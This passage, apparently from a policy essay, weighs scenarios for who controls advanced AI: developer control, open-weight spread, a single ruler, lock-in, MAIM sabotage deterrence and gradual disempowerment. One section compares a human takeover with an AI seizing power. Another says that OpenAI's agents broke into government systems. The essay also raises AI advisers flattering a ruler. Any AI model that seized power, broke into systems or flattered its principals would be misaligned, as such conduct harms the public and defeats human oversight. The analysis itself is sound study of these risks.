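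Their claim is about what would be feasible, and is little guide to whether anyone will do it. Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI might produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he listed this among the weakest points of his own case, called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and linked to some informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 paper is much more thorough, but no one has tested its argument on a real institution, and no one could test the part about millions of years.

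MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the same developments that help someone take power could help them keep it. An automated army and civil service would remove most of the insiders who have usually overthrown dictators. AI could also search vast amounts of surveillance data for dissenters. Researchers are working on reliable lie detection, which would let a ruler question the few remaining human officials every week.

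The ruler could keep the machines loyal by saving a copy of a model that had proved perfectly obedient, then regularly replacing the whole workforce with copies of it. Religions and states have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions word for word. But each generation has read those texts in its own way, whereas new copies of a model would interpret a text as the original did.

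AI might also make promises binding. Two governments could build a treaty into their automated armies and let each other verify it, and the treaty might remain in force even after both regretted it. A ruler could commit to retaliating against any attack, even if the consequences for the ruler were terrible, which would discourage foreign governments from attacking. Machines could also enforce a promise to keep generals in their posts, which could reassure those who expect the ruler to dismiss them after the takeover. However, every such promise limits the ruler's power, and a ruler who made enough of them would be sharing control.

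Finally, people might become able to shape preferences directly, including their own children's. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a religious believer who uses advances in neuroscience to make losing faith much harder. A ruler could offer or impose something similar, though shaping preferences directly is the most speculative of these mechanisms.

### What could still bring the ruler down

Machines that always obey the ruler may not preserve the regime, because they will also follow new orders if the ruler grows gentler, falls under someone's influence or becomes senile. If they instead hold to the ruler's original wishes, the regime can survive those changes, but the ruler no longer has the final say. At the extreme, this lock-in replaces the single ruler with machines carrying out instructions that no living person can revise.

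Someone also has to inherit command. An heir named early has a motive to remove the ruler. If the ruler never names one, the machines may have no lawful commander when the ruler dies. Better medicine might postpone the problem for decades, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to lengthen healthy lives considerably, but the ruler could still die in an accident.

Soldiers that run copies of the same AI model share its weaknesses. In a human army, plotters have to win over many officers one by one, but an intruder who finds a flaw in a copied model may gain control of every unit that runs it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this makes hacking especially attractive to a foreign enemy, who could use the army as well as disable it. The ruler could reduce the danger by running several different models, but would then have to keep them all loyal.

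The saved copy would also become outdated. A ruler with foreign rivals can't keep using a model from 2035 while they use one from 2045, and if he trains a better one, he has to establish again whether it is loyal. Only a ruler of the whole world could safely stop improving the model. The case for lock-in is therefore much stronger for a world ruler than for a national one. AI could greatly reduce a national ruler's risk of defection at home, but he would still be exposed to foreign attack and new technology.

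### Companies under repeated threat of seizure

The greatest yearly risk to Developer control probably comes from the sponsors' own government. A company has to avoid seizure under every president or parliament, in every war scare and after every accident, because a single seizure would end its control. Suppose that each year there is a 3 per cent chance of seizure and a further 2 per cent chance that rivals outside the sponsors' control catch up for good. The sponsors would then have about a 30 per cent chance of keeping the final say until the end of 2050.

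A seizure could be temporary. The US government took over the country's railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920. Even a temporary seizure would refute the claim that sponsors keep the final say indefinitely, because the state would decide when to return their systems.

The other shocks are more ordinary: founders grow old, shares change hands, and employees leave to start competitors, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. A company might survive all of this while control passes to people with quite different aims, so a forecast of Developer control is less informative about who will decide than it seems.

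### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Foreign governments are a threat too. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang believe that no major power would let a rival acquire superintelligence unopposed. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. States would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage them all from making one.

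The sabotage would escalate by steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers don't attack because the victim would retaliate, but MAIM works differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that helps to explain why. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

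(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of acting at all. Take *I* as 1 and *D* as 100. With an even chance of disarming the enemy, the prize has to be worth more than 102. If the chance is 10 per cent, it has to be worth more than 910, so secure retaliatory forces make attack unattractive. In a race to build human-level AI, the paper argues, nobody has a second strike, because the loser can no longer hurt the winner. That conclusion assumes that winning brings total domination. If it does, rivals have to act before the winner finishes, which is what MAIM asks them to do.

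Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025. A government could also make the opposite mistake and attack a rival that was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service. And spies who get close enough to measure a project can steal from it, so spying meant to steady the race could speed it up.

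A second group of objections concerns the line that would trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines Hendrycks's example of such a line, a fleet of AIs doing AI research entirely by themselves. Companies will automate their research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross it. MAIM's supporters also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state can't convincingly threaten to respond to activity that it can't detect without those inspections.

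MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can return to a saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other, and both have carried on more slowly. The threat of delay seems a weak deterrent to a government that expects to win or lose everything.

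Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that governments will be tempted to attack whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make this less dangerous. They say a threat can work without a precise trigger. For example, American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack on the power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no one has tried to find out. They also argue that states could carry out the threat, since the largest data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware, give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and depend on supply chains that a strong state could block for months or years.

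In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive lead when the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn those months into an enormous gap, as Cotra also thinks. If they are right, MIRI's point about delay is weaker too, because a government three months behind would only have to delay its rival's project by three months, not stop it, provided its own project wasn't delayed as well.

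It is uncertain whether any government would go to war to stop a rival from developing superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China fighting a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, especially while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could make a government willing to take a similar risk. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces so many advanced chips and is already a likely place for a war to start.

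Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, were among MAIM's earliest critics, and two of them have since worked on alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals gain little by attempting one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds restraint and assurances on both sides. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters warn that a state hardening its data centres may appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. RAND's approach seems safer if neither side is close to a decisive lead, because it removes the reward for striking first, but if one side is close, the other will fear a well-protected project.

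Sponsors lose some control under either approach. A company can't shoot down missiles or run its own counter-espionage service, so it has to ask its government for protection. The government will then want to vet staff, choose sites and know what the company is training. If the two governments made a deal instead, they would have to send inspectors into private data centres. Foreign sabotage may therefore end Developer control even if it destroys no chips.

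### Open spread and the need for watchers

No one can recall a model once its weights are public, so in one sense Open spread is the most durable of the three scenarios. But the rough equality its supporters hope for is much less secure. If powerful AI lets small groups cause mass death, people will want somebody to stop them, and whoever does may end up ruling, as Herd warned.

If a billion people had an AI that could design a weapon capable of killing millions, and one in a hundred million of them tried to use such a weapon in a given year, there would be ten attempts that year. The authorities would have to stop 99.8 per cent of attempts to keep the yearly chance of a successful attack at about 2 per cent, and 99.99 per cent to reduce it to 0.1 per cent.

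Ordinary policing doesn't come close to that, because it relies on suspects giving themselves away. Bostrom's essay on the vulnerable world describes a system that might, in a thought experiment he calls the high-tech panopticon. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, and AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers when it detects something suspicious. Bostrom does not recommend building this. A government that could watch every basement for weapons could also watch every union meeting and every conversation between a journalist and a source. Whoever ran the surveillance would have most of the power, even though the public would still have the weights.

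How far the argument applies depends on what an attack requires. If every dangerous germ needed custom-made DNA from a few hundred suppliers, inspectors could watch the suppliers and leave everyone else alone. With Buterin's defences, such as cleaner indoor air, fewer attacks would succeed even if nobody caught the attackers. Both approaches become less effective if weapons are small, cheap and easy to make at home. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a single aircraft hangar could hold one armed drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth. Inspectors would struggle to find such a stockpile by counting chips.

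The surveillance argument is therefore convincing if individuals can cause mass destruction and defenders have no easy way to stop them. The hacking of autumn 2026 was nothing like that. If that situation does arise, people will have strong reasons to accept central power, and they may have little time to decide who should hold it.

### When growth widens a lead

A second process could end Open spread without any attack. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can build more AI and robots, the growth rate may rise over time, and a country that starts slightly earlier will then pull further ahead, even if the other follows the same path.

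MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example. The follower's economy has size e^(t²) at time *t*, and the leader is one unit of time ahead, at e^((t+1)²). The leader's economy is larger by a factor of

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is 2.7 at the start, about 20 at *t* = 1 and nearly 150 at *t* = 2. With ordinary exponential growth of the form e^t, the factor would have stayed at 2.7.

That example shows how the process works but exaggerates the effect of a small lead, because a leader who starts 2.7 times as large is already far ahead. If the leader is only a tenth of a unit ahead, its economy is 1 per cent larger at the start, 23 per cent larger at *t* = 1 and 51 per cent larger at *t* = 2. That is a large change in relative strength but far from total domination. How far the gap widens depends on the size of the lead and on how long growth keeps accelerating before energy, land or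 raw materials limit it.

Followers can also catch up by copying, which is usually cheaper than inventing, especially when models are open-weight. But copying a model doesn't give them the power stations or chip factories they need. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that authoritarian states might grow faster, because they can force people to save more and ignore environmental rules.

The leader might never have to threaten anyone. In the most distant example, a country with an early lead in space industry claims resources beyond Earth and eventually dwarfs all the others without making any of them poorer. Foreign governments would have no obvious moment to object. But a government that saw the gap coming might attack while it still had a chance, so accelerating growth adds to the danger of sabotage or war described above.

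### When economies and states stop needing people

The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could undermine all three scenarios even if every AI obeys its owner. They distinguish the influence people use deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy, from the influence people have simply because others need their work. The second kind is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

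Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and household spending accounts for nearly 70 per cent. Workers earn money, spend it on what they want, and so direct what companies produce. If AI does the work, most of that money goes to the owners of machines and land, and companies produce what those owners want instead. This change can begin before the AI is ready. A student who expects AI to take over accountancy won't train as an accountant, and firms that expect the same won't hire trainees, so a few years later the firms need the AI more than they otherwise would have.

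Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment would occur if, for example, the economy grew tenfold while households' share of income fell from 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Households would be twice as rich, but their share of economic influence would have fallen by four fifths. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Relative disempowerment is more dangerous in one respect, because people whose incomes are doubling have little reason to resist while resistance could still succeed.

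Under Developer control, competition may push sponsors into approving plans they can't judge. Under Open spread, everybody owns a capable assistant, but it earns its owner little if everyone else's can do the same job. A Single ruler's subjects have hardly any influence left to lose. The ruler is safer, at least if no foreign rivals remain, because competition forces people to hand decisions over. This gives a world ruler another durability advantage over the other two arrangements.

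*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these accounts, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is doubtful. Mass unemployment would reduce the spending that helps pay for AI, and angry workers could still vote and strike during the early stages. Governments might also slow the process out of fear alone. But an interruption would only delay the process unless people used it to change the rules.

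Pensioners are another reason for doubt. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments treat them rather well because they vote. The comparison is imperfect, since workers expect to become pensioners themselves and the state still needs those workers. Oil states are a closer comparison. Saudi Arabia's rulers could live off oil instead of taxes, and its people have never elected a national legislature. Norway also became rich from oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil in 1969 and has remained one. Apparently, a state can keep serving people whose labour it doesn't need if they secured their rights beforehand. But Norway still relies on human soldiers, officials and judges, and a fully automated state would not.

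Obedient AI could also help people defend themselves. A voter with a good AI adviser might understand a budget or a treaty better than a minister does today, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's effect on human reasoning to be good on balance. Shares or a guaranteed income would preserve people's spending power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such schemes could keep people prosperous, but doubt that people would keep their say over the economy's direction. Their case is strongest as a warning about where incentives will lead. They do not show that people will fail to resist, and nobody can yet estimate the yearly risk.

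### What each scenario may turn into

If any of the three scenarios ended, it would probably change into one of the others or into something else. Simple collapse is unlikely because the people, machines and data centres would still be there.

| Starting point | What it tends to turn into | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Developer control | Control by the state | The government acts while it has other suppliers, or takes charge in return for protecting data centres |
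| Developer control | A Single ruler | One person controls the company, AI replaces the staff who could refuse orders, and the company outgrows the state |
| Developer control | Open spread | Rivals keep catching up, and some of them publish their best weights |
| Open spread | Central rule through surveillance | Individuals can cause mass death cheaply and in secret, and defences lag behind |
| Open spread | Dominance by one country or company | Growth keeps accelerating, and followers can copy the models but not the industry behind them |
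| A Single ruler of one country | Rule by a successor or a foreign power | The ruler dies without an accepted heir, or rivals build better AI |
| A Single ruler of the whole world | Lock-in, possibly under machines that outlive the ruler | No rivals remain, and the machines preserve both their loyalty and the ruler's original wishes |
| Any of the three | People hold the titles but decide very little | Competition rewards whoever hands the most decisions to AI, and people have not secured their income and rights beforehand |

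## Would any of the three be good to live under?

The longer an arrangement lasts, the more it matters what life is like under it, so a reader who thinks a scenario could arise and last still has to judge whether it would be good to live under. People often disagree about this because they apply different standards, and the same arrangement can do very well by one standard and badly by another.

### Five standards

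The most familiar standard is welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. An obedient superintelligence could cure diseases and make everyone rich under any of the three scenarios, if whoever gave the orders wanted that.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls it domination when one party can interfere in another's choices and nothing forces it to respect the other's interests. By this standard, a Single ruler would leave nobody else free, however kind the ruler was. Pettit also distinguishes domination by the state from domination by private people. Open spread might reduce the first, because officials would find it hard to bully a public with powerful AI, but increase the second, because people's neighbours would have it too.

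Legitimacy concerns whether the controllers have a right to rule. Most modern accounts tie it to consent or elections. Joseph Raz proposed a different test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do, and does so better than relying on their own judgment would. Raz excluded matters that people ought to decide for themselves. A ruler with a superintelligent adviser might pass this test on medicine or traffic and still dominate everybody in Pettit's sense.

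Some people care most about avoiding the worst outcomes. Suppose one arrangement has a 95 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 5 per cent chance of one worth −1,000, while another guarantees a future worth 40. The first has the higher average, at 45, but a cautious person could reasonably choose the second.

The last standard is room to correct moral mistakes. Slavery had respectable defenders for thousands of years, and people today are probably wrong about something comparable. An arrangement that made everyone content but prevented anyone from discovering or fixing such an error would score well on welfare but badly on this standard.

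### Two views of an all-powerful ruler

Seth Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated the merits of the Single ruler scenario on LessWrong in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* (2026). They exchanged private drafts and revised them in response to each other about ten times over a month. They still disagreed when they published their final statements.

cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse when a ruler had more power over them and answered to fewer people. His example is Leopold II, who treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. A ruler with superintelligence would not need forced labour to collect rubber, but cousin_it denies that this would protect anyone. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and it took their land. Even a ruler with land and wealth to spare might prefer to create new beings,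 or to keep some of the existing people and discard the rest.

A well-meaning ruler worries cousin_it too. Such a person could force gay people into conversion therapy, or try to produce a new type of citizen as the Soviet government did. A wise AI adviser might object, but cousin_it argues that rulers don't want such advisers, citing the US government's demand that Anthropic loosen its limits on Claude. A flattering AI could make the ruler so self-important that other people seemed hardly real. If several such rulers competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would win.

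Herd draws the opposite conclusion from much the same history. He thinks nearly everyone is basically good, meaning that they wish others well more than they wish them harm. He thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than average and behaved badly because of their circumstances. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured. Russian nobles in the last decades of serfdom would have been poorer without serfs, and some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. Many more people died because of ignorance. One Soviet regional chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed, and then killed himself.

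A loyal superintelligence would remove all these pressures. Its owner would have no rivals to fear, would lose almost nothing by making everyone else rich, and could get the truth by asking the AI. Herd therefore thinks that secure power "probably purifies". He expects that over decades or centuries the ruler would hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, ask the AI whether they had a point, and gradually improve. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd gives 90 to 99 per cent odds of a good or very good long-term outcome, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance that the person who gains control is truly horrible.

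He calls these guesses very uncertain and thinks the early years could be rough. He would prefer a small cooperative group to one person, and a group that takes direction from the public to either. Both writers would rather that nobody built superintelligence yet, or that it acted on humane values instead of obeying a particular person. Herd argues for one ruler only as the lesser evil, partly because he fears what broad distribution would bring.

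### How far the history supports them

Herd admits that he learned about Russian serfdom entirely by asking AI models. His general point still holds, because much historical cruelty did bring somebody land, labour or money, but it doesn't explain all cruelty. Nazi Germany murdered people whose work it badly needed, during a war it was losing, because its leaders believed that those people should not exist. With a superintelligence to do that work, the regime would have lost less by killing them. cousin_it's warning about ideology fits this case better than Herd's list of pressures.

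One reader objected that Herd had shown powerful people to be worse than he thinks. Someone who ruins a thousand lives for a modest profit cares almost nothing about those lives, and removing the profit wouldn't make them care more. Herd replied that a little goodwill is enough when generosity is nearly free. If AI made the world's output a thousand times larger and the ruler gave away 1 per cent of it, everyone else would share ten times what the world produces today. This is a fair answer on welfare, provided that the ruler has some goodwill and it extends to everyone. It doesn't address the complaint about freedom, because the ruler could stop the payments at any time.

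cousin_it's best historical example supports a different conclusion from the one he draws. Famines killed many millions in India under British rule, and nothing on that scale happened after independence. The economist Amartya Sen explained the change by elections and a free press, which punish a government that lets people starve. Indians gained the power to remove their rulers, but they didn't each receive an army. The example is therefore evidence for accountable government, and says little about whether everyone should hold the most powerful AI.

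### Does secure power improve people?

Herd says that psychology indirectly supports his view, but he cites no studies, and the research is mixed. In five experiments by Jon Maner and Nicole Mead (2010), leaders mostly served their groups. But when their position was insecure, leaders with a strong desire for dominance withheld information and excluded skilled members, which fits Herd's claim that insecurity makes leaders worse.

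In an experiment by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), participants played a game for real money in which a leader could take more by shrinking the group's total, and the followers could do nothing about it. Leaders with more followers and more options behaved worse. Honest participants behaved better at first, but power made them behave worse too. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their self-image, and less selfish if it mattered a great deal. On that evidence, secure power would amplify a ruler's character more than improve it.

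This evidence can't settle the question, because the experiments lasted minutes or hours and involved small stakes, and some well-known results in the field are now in doubt. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had just recalled having power were worse at taking another person's point of view, but a large replication ten years later found no such effect. No one has ever held total power for a century, so nobody has been able to study what that does to a person.

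A reader of the debate gave a reason to doubt Herd's view that time would purify the ruler. People often improve because they can no longer distract themselves from something wrong in their lives. A ruler who is always comfortable may never feel that need, and may ask the AI for some other change first. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the ruler asks for honest moral guidance and takes it, and a 2 per cent chance that he makes himself permanently unwilling to. The chance that guidance comes first is 1/(1 + 2), or one third, and a thousand extra years won't raise it. Herd answers that the ruler need not change, since ordinary goodwill with enough power behind it would already produce a decent world. This claim is more modest and more believable than the claim that time would purify him.

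### Who ends up with the power

Even if most people would rule well, the ruler will not be a random person. Herd thinks that fewer than 1 per cent of people are malevolent, but accepts that positions of power contain more than their share. If 1 per cent of people are malevolent and such a person is *k* times as likely as anyone else to end up with absolute power, the chance of a malevolent ruler is

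0.01*k* / (0.01*k* + 0.99).

With a tenfold selection effect (*k* = 10), that comes to about 9 per cent, and with a thirtyfold effect (*k* = 30), about 23 per cent. Herd's upper limit of 10 per cent therefore allows for a selection effect of up to roughly elevenfold.

Whether that is enough depends on the route to power. Karen Landay and colleagues (2019) combined many earlier studies of leadership and found that people with psychopathic traits were only slightly more likely to become leaders. But those studies mostly concerned ordinary organisations, where a candidate has to get on with colleagues. A coup selects for people willing to break the law and risk a massacre, and with AI they would not need to be liked. Herd thinks the sitting US president is the person most likely to gain control. Voters would then do some of the selecting, and he suggests putting a lot of effort into the 2028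 election. His estimate looks defensible for a leader who receives the power in office, but too low for one who seizes it.

### A human takeover or an AI takeover

Selection is also central to Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson. He compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. Although the second case drops the assumption that AI obeys, the comparison shows that obedience does little to guarantee a good outcome.

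Davidson thought that the AI systems of early 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans, whereas developers reward AI for behaving well and can watch it constantly. An average AI might therefore rule better than an average person. But only an AI whose training had failed would seize power, and because AI values could vary enormously, such an AI might be a dreadful ruler.

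He gives a reason to doubt this last step. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects laws and other people's authority, and training might fail to instil that respect but still give the AI fairly good aims. But a person who seized power would probably score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. People are also more likely than AI to hurt others out of revenge or for pleasure. Davidson accepts Herd's point that bad people may behave better once they have nothing left to gain, but leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

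The weakest premise is that future AI will be as pleasant as the chatbots of 2025. Davidson himself notes that developers increasingly train AI to complete tasks in automated environments, which rewards success more than kindness. OpenAI's agents have since broken into government systems, so how pleasant an AI is in conversation is poor evidence of how it will act on its own.

Readers who discussed *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong also objected that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unintended goals might cause extinction without caring either way. Extinction would end the chance of change that remains under a dictatorship. Another reader doubted that people would be safe even from an indifferent human ruler, because wants grow with wealth, and a ruler who found AI companions funnier and more attractive than people might replace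 people with them.

Which outcome is worse depends on the standard. Extinction is worse if room for correction matters most, but a sadist with a superintelligence could produce something worse than extinction. Davidson's argument gives developers a reason not to build AI that will carry out any order, though it gives no one a reason to welcome an AI takeover. If developers succeeded in making AI that obedient, the danger would come from the people giving the orders instead of from a technical failure.

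### Decent rulers who aim too low

A ruler who was neither cruel nor foolish could still waste most of what was possible. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future, and a "eutopia" if it achieves at least 90 per cent. They argue that without a serious, coordinated effort, only a narrow range of futures would be even mostly great.

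Herd's list of risks includes an example of how this could happen. Suppose a kind ruler ends poverty and disease but never accepts that some AI systems have feelings. If there were a thousand such systems for every human, and most of them suffered, the result would be a moral disaster, even though the world looked like a paradise. The ruler would gain nothing from this mistake, but it could last as long as he did because nobody could overrule him.

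In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill gives rough estimates that humanity's chance of surviving this century is above 80 per cent, but that a surviving world would achieve less than 10 per cent of the best feasible value. If we treat these limits as exact figures, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the maximum. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 10 per cent, and doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16 per cent. The argument depends on the contested view that a vast and flourishing civilisation is worth far more than a happy Earth. Someone who thinks a healthy, free and prosperous planet is already close to the best possible would put the 10 per cent figure much higher and be less worried about the quality of the future.

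A narrow target may not be hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for them. Whether a ruler would aim for the best future, and notice when he was missing it, depends on how freely others could argue with him and whether he had to listen. A single ruler's errors are also all of one kind, whereas a society with many decision-makers can try different answers and compare them.

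### One holder or ten

Cautious people often want power spread among more people because they think it's dangerous to rely on one. We can calculate when that helps by assuming that anyone who holds a superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of being someone who would use it for something terrible if they could.

With one ruler, the risk of disaster is then 5 per cent. If ten people each hold such an AI and can act alone, one bad holder is enough to cause disaster, and the chance of at least one among the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the ten share one AI that acts only when six of them agree, disaster requires at least six bad holders, and the chance falls to about three in a million.

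These figures assume that the holders' characters are independent, which is doubtful. The same president might appoint all ten, or the same ambitious people might compete for all the seats. Holders who start out decent may corrupt or frighten one another, and all of them may rely on one AI adviser with a hidden flaw. The last column of the table keeps each holder's risk at 5 per cent but adds a 1 per cent chance that a common cause makes all ten disastrous at once.

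| Arrangement | Risk if holders are independent | Risk with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 5% | 5% |
| Ten holders, any one can act | 40% | 34% |
| Ten holders, two must agree | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Ten holders, three must agree | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Ten holders, six must agree | 0.0003% | 1.0% |

The common cause makes the majority rule thousands of times riskier than it first appeared, though still safer than one ruler. If all ten holders were certain to turn out alike, the risk would be 5 per cent in every row, and sharing power among them would not reduce it.

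Four of the five rows have ten holders, but the risk among independent holders in those rows ranges from 40 per cent to almost zero because the rows differ in how many holders must agree before acting. Ten holders are more dangerous than one if any two can act together, and safer if three have to agree. Open spread of an AI capable of mass destruction resembles the second row, but with far more than ten people. Supporters of spread who say that defenders would stop the bad holder are in effect denying that anyone could act alone. Only institutions that require joint consent put a society in the lower rows, and none of the three scenarios includes them.

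Requiring agreement blocks good actions as well as bad ones. Suppose the holders are doing something gravely wrong, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of recognising it. The chance that at least six of the ten recognise it is about 5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for one ruler. The rule that best prevents a disaster may therefore preserve a moral mistake. A sensible arrangement might require wide agreement for anything irreversible and let a few people easily stop or reopen a decision, but we can't tell in advance from the arithmetic which decisions need which rule.

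### What companies owe people who never chose them

Developer control does tolerably well on welfare as long as sponsors need customers. It also avoids some of the selection that a coup would bring, since founders usually rise by persuading investors and staff. But if the leading companies remain separate and each can act alone, the risk that at least one has a terrible owner grows with the number of companies, as in the second row of the table.

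Developer control does poorly by Pettit's standard. When Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for domestic surveillance, it protected Americans who had never dealt with the company. But they had no say in the decision, and Anthropic could have decided the other way. Protection that depends on a company's goodwill is like the restraint of a kindly master. Competition helps customers who dislike one company's rules, but it does nothing for people who never signed a contract and so can't cancel one, such as a worker whose employer buys an AI to replace her or a foreigner whose government depends on an American model.

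The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers should make as much money as they can for the owners, within the law and ordinary ethical custom, and leave social aims to elected governments. That argument justifies a company's power only if a government can set the rules, so it doesn't justify Developer control, where the government can't. The management scholar R. Edward Freeman held that managers should weigh the interests of everyone a company affects. That would treat outsiders better, but managers would decide how much each interest counts, and outsiders still couldn't dismiss them.

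American law offers a more useful precedent. In the 1870s, nine firms ran the Chicago warehouses that grain from several states had to pass through, and they set their prices together. The Supreme Court ruled in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control to the extent of that interest. By the same reasoning, if society comes to depend on a few AI systems, their owners would owe the public fair access, reasons for cutting anyone off, an appeal to somebody outside the company, and compensation for people they harm.

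Developers would also have a duty to give people who never chose them a chance to change the arrangement. This duty is the hardest to reconcile with developer control. A company that let courts or voters overrule it about its most capable systems would have a much better claim to legitimacy, but it would no longer have the final say.

### Whom the public trusts

Polls bear on legitimacy, though they can't show who would rule well, and Americans show little wish to be governed by AI companies. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from November 2026 in which 33 per cent of US adults expressed confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74 per cent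 had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 3 per cent had a lot.

Young adults are no more trusting. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a survey that asked over 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine executives to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35 per cent, and 69 per cent distrusted Sam Altman.

Most respondents to a Pew survey from February 2026 distrusted both the government and companies on AI. The Next Web (2026) reported that 67 per cent had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Partisanship affects the answers. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats, whose party was out of power, had become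 more doubtful than Republicans about government. Voters in a June poll nevertheless saw Big Tech as a greater threat than big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*.

People still want public authorities to act. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said in an autumn poll that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though few thought either party would handle AI better. A person can believe both that government should hold a power and that the present one would use it badly. Independent checks are more popular than either potential controller. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. More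 respondents feared people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than feared AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent).

Some of the polling deserves caution. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters of both parties want the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned that poll. Few people would side with billionaires when the choice is put that way. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues, so their preference may not yet affect many votes.

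The survey experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a better test, because respondents chose between whole packages of regulation instead of answering one loaded question. Even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government authority over AI to private authority, though this comparison was exploratory. Nearly all these polls surveyed only Americans, but the companies' systems affect billions of people who can't vote in the United States and can't sue in its courts as easily as citizens can.

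## Arrangements that divide control

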